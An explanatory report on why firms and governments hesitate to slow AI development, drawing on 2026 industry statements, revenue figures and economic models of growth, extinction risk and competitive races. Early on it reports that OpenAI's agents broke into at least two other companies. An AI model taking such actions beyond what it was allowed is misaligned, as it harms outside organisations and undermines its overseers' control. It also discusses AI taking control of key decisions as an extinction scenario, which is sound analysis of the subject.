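# Why governments and firms hesitate to restrain AI development even when they foresee harm

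## Demand for AI and the gap between warnings and action

Restraint in AI development is any measure, voluntary or imposed, that slows, limits or sets conditions on the development or release of AI systems. For example, a company might hold back a model that did badly in safety tests, or a government might require companies to get a licence, undergo an audit or stay under a limit on computing power. Restraint matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

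Leaders of these companies say openly that their products could do serious harm. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of bioterrorism, misuse by authoritarian governments, job losses and the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems smarter than any human. He and his competitors still build such systems. Some restraint does happen. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its own agents had broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and American export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). But such an episode delays one company briefly while the rest of the field continues.

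### What the developers said in 2026

The best-known statements come from the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. On a panel there in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

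Amodei's position was less definite than some later accounts suggest. Transformer, and after it the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Racing to Ruin*, credit him with the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But the World Economic Forum transcript of the session and a second transcript from Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, attribute them to Hassabis. He was responding to a remark that everyone should hope for powerful AI to take a little longer, which is weaker than a proposal to pause. Amodei said that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, and that he wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expects. He said he could not simply slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to reach. So Hassabis favoured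 a pause if everyone joined it, while Amodei wanted more time but doubted that anyone could arrange it.

Six months later, on 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter on the same theme, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 two days later (Axios). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities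 without stopping it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Few industries have produced anything similar. Money and customers were pouring in during the same months, even though one could reasonably have expected a slowdown to follow.

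### Who wants more AI, and how much

Demand for AI is what customers, investors and governments will pay or give up to have more capable AI sooner. They want different things, so one group may find a limit on AI development intolerable even if another would accept it.

Customers want AI to do work for them, and the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and so had to publish its accounts. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's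 *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year before.

The 2026 figures are weaker evidence than full annual accounts would be, because American rules do not require companies to have part-year accounts audited. All these figures also describe one fast-growing company, which may have won some of its business from rivals. They are not comparable with many of the revenue figures in the press. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had gone from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025, yet the prospectus reports revenue of $5.0 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together. He was probably quoting a "run-rate", which multiplies recent sales up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, a run-rate is far higher than the revenue it has actually earned.

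Investors want a share of what those customers will pay later. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in capital by the end of June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year also reflects investors' enthusiasm. An accounting charge accounts for $72.4 billion of the loss, and it arose because the company's valuation rose sharply, which increased the value of notes that convert into shares. Press reports have suggested a valuation above $2 trillion, but the company left that figure blank in its prospectus.

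Planned spending is on the same scale. Kahawatungu adds up Anthropic's named contracts for computing power to about $637 billion, while a Register article that Tsai quotes puts the commitments at nearly $1 trillion. A company with bills that large has to keep selling, and a slowdown that customers noticed would leave it paying for machines it could not fully use.

Governments want growth and military strength, and their demand is harder to express in money. In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and argued that countries that embrace it could pull away from those that do not. That same month Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, complained of AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark that Transformer says was reportedly about Anthropic. Governments also have reason to worry about share prices. Axios says that companies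 whose value depends on the AI story make up about 40% of the American stock market, and that a third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. It names no source for either number, and "depends on the AI story" is a loose category, but even if the true figures were half as large, a sharp slowdown would hurt many voters.

### Externalities, dilemmas and assurance

People buy and build things they think dangerous partly because demand is strong, and partly because the person who decides does not bear all the consequences. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a driver who joins a crowded motorway thinks about her own delay but not about the minute she adds for everyone behind her. Similarly, a developer that releases a risky model collects the revenue, while much of the damage from an accident would fall on strangers. If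 the developer holds the model back, it bears the whole loss from the delay but shares the added safety with everybody.

The danger is usually expressed as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A worn tyre that has held so far has a rising hazard rate, because each month of wear makes a blowout in the next month more likely. A constant hazard rate of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year, and 2% a month gives about 22%.

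Competition discourages restraint through a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not restraining itself, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both held back. Two bakeries on one street, for example, may both prefer to close on Sundays. But if only one closes, the other can take its customers, so both open seven days a week and get about the same trade as if they had both closed on Sundays.

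The table puts two AI firms in the bakers' position. Each number is one firm's payoff on an arbitrary scale, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If the rival races, the firm gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. The firm therefore races in either case. The rival reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. A promise of restraint from the rival does not help, because racing is more profitable for the firm when the rival keeps that promise.

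If the 4 is changed to a 2, racing still beats restraint against a rival that races, but restraint is now the better choice against a rival that holds back, by 3 to 2. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to restrain itself if, and only if, it is confident that the other will too. Two people about to lift a wardrobe are in the same position, since each is willing to lift only if the other does. With these numbers, the firm should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Both firms could still end up racing, but only because each suspects that the other will race.

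As the risk of disaster rises relative to profit, firms that would have raced whatever their rivals did can come to prefer stopping if their rivals stop too. Suppose a firm gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both it and its rival stop, 1 if both race, and nothing if it stops alone or disaster strikes. Once the chance of disaster passes 25%, racing alone is worth less than 3, so the firm would rather stop if its rival does. If the rival races, the firm still does better to race, since even a 50% risk leaves it with an expected payoff of 0.5 rather than nothing. Fudenberg and Koh work out a continuous version of this reasoning. In their model, a firm whose rival has stopped compares the proportion by which a further advance would raise its future profits with the hazard rate that comes with the advance. If another month of work would raise all later profits by 3%, the firm goes on when the risk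 of ending those profits is 1% and stops when it is 5%.

Axios and Transformer both describe the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be an assurance game, in which each firm would stop if it expected the others to stop. The statements of 2026 are consistent with both, since firms in either game would welcome a pause that bound everyone. The test would be whether a firm stops when its rivals have already stopped and nothing obliges it to follow, and no such case has arisen. The difference matters in practice because a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties or some other change to the payoffs, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each firm to see what the others are doing and believe that they will keep to it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing the July letter that fits an assurance game, saying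 that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

Confidence can be hard to establish, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, they can keep each other racing forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens when firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, even if each would stop if the other did.

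### Three meanings of hesitation

People who keep building or buying AI may hesitate to restrain it for different reasons. Some think the chance of harm is close to zero, so they see no need for restraint. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, points out that many people doubt AI systems will ever improve themselves faster than humans can follow.

Others expect AI to cause harm but think restraint would do more harm than good. They would dispute the table's value of 3 for a joint slowdown. If the slowdown delayed medicines and growth for long enough, it could leave everyone worse off than the race does, and then even a perfectly enforced agreement would be a mistake.

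An actor may also want restraint but be unable to achieve it alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Hassabis and Amodei describe their own positions in much the same way. Their statements are limited evidence that they want restraint, because an executive who says he would stop if everyone else did gives up nothing unless such an agreement is offered.

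Better evidence of danger might persuade the doubters, and cheaper safeguards might persuade those who object to the cost. People who feel trapped by competition need an agreement or rule that sets the same limit on every competitor at the same time. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about which of these groups is largest and has the most power.

Observers take six views of the gap between warnings and action. Some think restraint would mean giving up too much, above all in health and prosperity. Others blame competition, which puts any firm that stops by itself at a disadvantage. Many American officials and developers fear that slowing down would let another country win, and they usually mean China. Sceptics hold that the harms are still too uncertain to justify limits. Critics of the industry reply that hesitation benefits companies and investors at the public's expense. More hopeful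 observers argue that restraint is possible and cite the history of other dangerous technologies as proof.

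## The view that restraint would forgo too much

People who think restraint would forgo too much start from the harm people already suffer without advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. If AI could eventually prevent even one in ten of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to around six million deaths that it could have prevented.

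Delay would also reduce income. An economy that grows at 10% a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years, while one that grows at 2% is 1.2 times as large. If the fast growth starts a year late, then for as long as that growth lasts, people are about 7% poorer than they would have been without the delay.

The argument is that a risk can be worth taking when the alternative is also bad, not that AI is safe. A patient with severe heart disease, for example, may agree to an operation that might kill her. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more common one with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is in no danger. Economists have tried to work out how much risk is worth taking, which depends on how large the benefits are.

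### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagines a social planner, meaning a decision-maker who gives everyone's welfare equal weight and can switch AI on or off. The AI makes people richer, but it could kill everyone at any time while it runs. The planner has to decide how long to run it.

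Let g be the yearly growth in consumption per person that AI brings, and d the yearly chance that it causes human extinction. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. If people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption from then on, and if they die, their utility (a measure of how well off they are) is zero. The planner picks the T that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by utility.

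Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by g but brings a chance d of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures life in units of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million. If she has 40 years left, that is $250,000 for each year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

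Another year of AI therefore costs d × v and gains g, with both measured as shares of a year's consumption. The planner should keep going while d × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g/d.

Calculus gives the same rule. If u(c) is the utility of consumption c and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit, expected utility e^(−dT)u(c) peaks where d·u(c) = g·c·u′(c). Dividing both sides by d·c·u′(c) gives u(c)/(c·u′(c)) = g/d, where the left-hand side is v.

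Suppose g is 10% and d is 1%, so g/d is 10. Jones says he made up the risk figure, and he chose a growth rate five times the American average to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Since v starts at 6, below 10, the planner turns the AI on. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so v rises. If utility is logarithmic, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

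If the yearly risk of human extinction is 1%, this planner runs the AI for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. By comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/d) is only 5, below the threshold of 6, and the planner never turns the AI on. The decision therefore depends on whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 2%, which nobody knows.

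### Why risk aversion matters so much

The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit. The table shows both cases, calculated from Jones's assumptions.

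| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility with a coefficient of 1 | Utility with a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 |

With a coefficient of 1, running the AI for 40 years gives a 67% chance of a utility of 10. That is worth 6.7 on average, more than the utility of 6 that people have without AI. With a coefficient of 2, the same run gives a 67% chance of a utility just under 7, which is worth only 4.7 on average, so the planner refuses it. In this case v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% above today's level, so the planner instead stops after about 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. A coefficient of 3 cuts the run to 2.4 years.

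Many economists use values above 1, which favour caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also regard these values as the most realistic. But the estimates come from studies of individuals' economic choices, and Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows whether the estimates apply to a risk that threatens the whole species.

Their limits are much stricter than Jones's. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%, but with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.28%.

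Much of this strictness comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. With a coefficient of 1.5, their assumptions imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. People who valued their lives that highly would rarely accept even the risk of driving to work. With Jones's value in the same formula, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to acceptable risk, although a higher coefficient still calls for more caution.

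One might also object that extinction is unlike other losses. Jones's planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild and have children. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower limits on risk.

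### How much growth is at stake

The growth forecast matters as much as the risk estimate. With v at 6, the planner accepts AI only if it brings more than six percentage points of growth for every percentage point of yearly extinction risk. If AI brought only 3% growth, the planner would refuse any risk above 0.5% a year.

There are reasons to doubt the high forecasts. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only if machines take over practically all the work in production or research, including the management decisions. As long as people have to make some of those decisions, the speed at which they make them limits growth. So the fastest growth would come only if AI took control of the main decisions, and Growiec and Prettner expect the danger of extinction in that same scenario. If people kept control, growth would be faster than today but would not explode, and humanity would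 avoid this particular danger.

If they are right, a rule that kept people in charge would prevent the fastest growth but also remove much of the risk. Their argument is theoretical, though, and they assume that enough investment will overcome shortages of energy and hardware. Those shortages could hold growth back even if AI did take over.

Jones's first model also overstates how much restraint would forgo, because it assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* by adding 2% growth without AI and spreading the risk over time. With utility close to logarithmic, these changes shorten the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

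Houlden also uses the extension to assess a six-month pause for safety work, supposing that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and that the pause would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the growth. But the losses are around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is 3.27%, so a planner who was unsure which case applied might well prefer to pause.

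Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, and at first found that pausing was seldom worthwhile. In August 2025 he published a correction, because his code had found choices that were better than similar ones but missed better choices that were very different. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some additional cases, so the original results cannot support a general claim that pausing is wasteful.

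### When AI also lengthens lives

The case against delay becomes much stronger if AI saves lives as well as making people richer. Jones examines this in a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently or never uses it, and all of the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, the economy grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk that the planner would accept.

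| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises it to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

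The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so each year counts 2% less than the one before. If AI halves the death rate, each year counts only 1.5% less, which makes the future as a whole worth a third more. The planner would then break even at a one-in-four chance of losing everything. Faster growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points of acceptable risk.

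Better health is therefore the strongest reason not to delay AI. But halving the death rate in this model means doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and nobody has shown AI can do that. The model also assumes that the life-saving AI and the dangerous AI are the same system. Bostrom points out that if weaker or more specialised AI produced an effective treatment for ageing, it could be worth waiting much longer for the most powerful systems. A policy that held back only the riskiest systems and let medical AI go ahead might lose far less than the table suggests.

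### Counting only the people alive now

Bostrom takes the argument from health furthest. He considers superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people in practically every field, and asks when launching it would be best for people who are alive today. He leaves everyone who is not yet born out of the calculation. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if

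(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The figure of 97% therefore depends heavily on the hope that AI will cure ageing.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of going well, which is a loss of two points. The gain and loss are about equal, so it is nearly time to launch. The table gives the best waiting times according to his formula.

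| Risk at the start | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a slow or moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting for it often achieves little, and if it is very fast, the wait is soon over. The justified delay is longer if people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, and shorter if life after the AI's launch would also be more enjoyable.

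Bostrom still sees a place for restraint. He expects safety research to go fastest once a superintelligent system exists and researchers can test it. He would therefore move quickly up to that point and then be ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully deploying the system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

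These results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. If humanity could survive for another million years, a year's delay would give up only a millionth of that time, but lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares equally about present and future people should therefore be willing to wait a long time for a small gain in safety. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on these grounds. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also warns that an overall judgement would have to include factors he leaves out.

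Even so, concern for the future can favour taking risks. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the future, but only if AI does nothing to lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because the planner cares about everyone who will ever live, and they would all live longer.

People alive today may also reject Bostrom's conclusion out of self-interest. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. Under Bostrom's formula, waiting could still be the better choice for him if he thinks the risk is high and research can reduce it.

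### Who gains and who bears the risk

Even if AI made everyone richer at the same rate, as in Jones's model, people would disagree about how much risk to take. Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2. By Jones's formula, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. Bostrom likewise expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain most from an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one.

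This argument assumes that poor and sick people would share in the benefits, but they might not. If most of the new income went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and get little in return. Neither Jones nor Bostrom used his model to test how the results change if the gains go mainly to the rich.

Decision-makers may also accept more risk than the public would. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept even larger ones. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders or company heads, whom they think unusually willing to gamble. They judge this from the leaders' careers and public appearances, which are weak evidence of how anyone feels about extinction.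 But their wider point does not depend on this evidence. Even if society should accept some risk, these models do not show that developers will choose the right amount.

### Spending on safety, and what real governments do

The cost of delay is a much weaker objection to safety work that can go on while AI development continues. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States' annual output per person of about $85,000.

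How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones shows that the amount spent on safety, as a fraction of the amount spent on consumption, should equal three numbers multiplied together:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, which he cautiously puts at 0.01
- the extinction risk itself, which he puts at 1%
- the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 years of consumption

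Multiplying these gives 1.8%, the share of its income the country should spend on safety. His fuller model gives much larger numbers. It assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the average is above 8%. These results all leave out future generations.

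The main weakness is that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. Jones finds that spending may not be worthwhile if the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that a society can accept large costs to avoid deaths. But some of that loss came from individuals choosing to stay at home, and Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

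A planner's model can show what a government should do, given certain values, but not why real governments act as they do. The planner controls AI everywhere and knows the size of the risk from the start, whereas governments control only their own territory and learn about the harms as they go. The planner also cares equally about everyone, while ministers answer mainly to their own voters and may lose office long before the benefits or disasters arrive. The models do show what someone must believe about growth, health and risk in order to reject a delay, so one reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* went too far in complaining that such a calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy". But a minister may oppose a pause simply because she expects it to cause job losses before the next election.

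Spending on safety is a better test of governments' motives. If they hesitated mainly because they wanted AI's benefits for their citizens, they would refuse long delays but spend generously to make AI safer. Even 1% of GDP would be about $850 a year for each American. Jones thinks current spending is very likely too low, and Growiec and Prettner call the shortfall alarming. The benefits lost to delay can explain why a government rejects a long pause, but not why it also spends so little on safety.

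## The view that competition keeps firms from stopping

Competition may help explain why so little money goes into safety. A company that spends an extra month testing an AI system gives its rivals a month to overtake it. Each company may therefore cut its own precautions, even if all of them would prefer a race in which everyone took more care. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, which differ in what the firms can see and what they decide. In most of these models, firms that fear a catastrophe still move faster than they would if they chose a speed together.

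### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of competition in AI development. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow the team down. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

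In *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, enmity means how much a team minds losing to another. It runs from 0 to 1, and a team with enmity e gets a value of 1 − e if another team wins. A team with an enmity of 0 is therefore as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 gets nothing from it.

A simple case with two teams shows why this matters. Let a team's safety level s be the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus s, the higher score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose the leading team's capability is 0.3 higher than the other's. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can win only by cutting its own level to just below s − 0.3. Winning is then worth s − 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It lets the leader win if

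s − 0.3 ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ 0.3/e.

With an enmity of 1, the leader can still win only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40%, and with an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The leading team can take more precautions when its lead is larger, and the lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. The gap is also small if all the teams have similar skill. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams and enmity are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill.

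Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous, with teams safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is. But a later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shows that information about rivals can either raise or lower the danger. Teams cut corners to win when they discover they are close, but compete less if they find they are far apart. News of a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous among companies that are nearly level.

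### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the effect of the number of firms more closely. In their model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

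Once there are enough firms, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it. This can be rational. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 60, and otherwise brings the winner 100. Winning is then worth 30 − 42 = −12 on average. Losing to a rival is worth −42 on average, because the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. So each firm tries to build AGI first, although it would prefer that nobody built it.

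Competitive pressure could explain how executives can warn about AI while investing billions in it. A company can also favour regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds its rivals too would relieve that pressure. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

In the model, limiting computing power always delays AGI, but when there are few firms, it can also make the result less safe because each firm has fewer resources for safety work. Dziuda told the University of Chicago that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, since private firms might respond by taking more care.

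Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay releasing a risky system so that it can learn from its rivals' experience without taking the risk itself. Rewards for moving first encourage firms to release sooner, and a premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

### When a firm decides to stop

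The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their precautions once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and decide at every moment whether to keep developing AI. A firm that stops keeps its technology but can never restart. Only developing new technology creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Each firm weighs the proportional gain in its later profits against the hazard rate. Competition affects this decision because the gain depends on how far the firm's rival has progressed.

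An illustration with invented numbers makes the rule concrete. Two firms share a market of fixed size. If they have developed their technology for t₁ and t₂ years, the first firm's share of the profit is

e^(a·t₁) / (e^(a·t₁) + e^(a·t₂)).

The parameter a, set here to 0.6, measures how strongly customers prefer the better product. Further work raises a firm's profit at a yearly rate of a times its rival's share, because the firm can still win the rival's customers. The hazard rate is 0.1 × t per year, where t is the age of the more advanced technology in years, so it reaches 10% after one year and 20% after two.

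| Years of development | Hazard rate per year | Gain if the rival never started | Gain if the firms are level | Chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 30% | 5% |
| 1.6 | 16% | 17% | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 30% | 9% | 30% | 36% |

A firm whose rival stays at zero soon has most of the market and little left to gain, so it stops after about 1.6 years. By then it has taken a 12% risk of disaster. Firms that stay level always have half the market left to win from each other, so the gain from continuing stays at 30% and the hazard does not match it until year three. By that point the chance of disaster has reached 36%.

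Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, the more advanced firm never stops before the earlier of these two dates or after the later one. A firm can safely stop at three years because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. But if one of these firms stopped after two years, the other would continue for about six more months and end up with 58% of the market. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, the firms either stop together at the later date or stop at different times before it.

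In this example, development never makes the market bigger, so the two firms would do best to agree not to start. Any risk they take is a pure loss to them as a pair, and competition can push that risk as high as 36%. But even a firm with no active rival takes a 12% risk, because it counts only its own profits and not the harm to anyone else.

The prediction that firms eventually stop also relies on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If a powerful system remains dangerous for as long as it exists, a firm stops when the proportional gain in profits from continuing is smaller than the growth in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. Suppose another year of work would raise profits by 5% and the hazard by one percentage point, and the firm discounts the future by 5% a year. If the hazard is already 5%, the threshold is 10% and the firm stops.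 If the hazard is already 45%, the threshold is 2% and the firm continues, because the existing hazard leaves it little expected future profit to lose.

### Slow news and distrust

When one firm stops, its rival may not find out immediately. Until it does, the rival keeps advancing and takes customers from the firm that stopped, and the danger continues. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop first, and both may continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped and the hazard does not grow without limit, they continue only a short time past that point, and this time shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in learning.

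Both firms could keep racing forever only if each took a very long time to learn that the other had stopped. In one of the paper's examples, where a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, an endless race is possible only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a 45% chance of disaster a year, the paper's formula gives a limit of seven years. A company would probably need far less time than either to notice that a competitor had stopped releasing better models.

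Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with a 63% yearly chance of disaster and news that takes two years on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would probably do so for nothing.
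- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects.
- Above 17%, stopping first can be worth the risk. If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of ending it is valuable.

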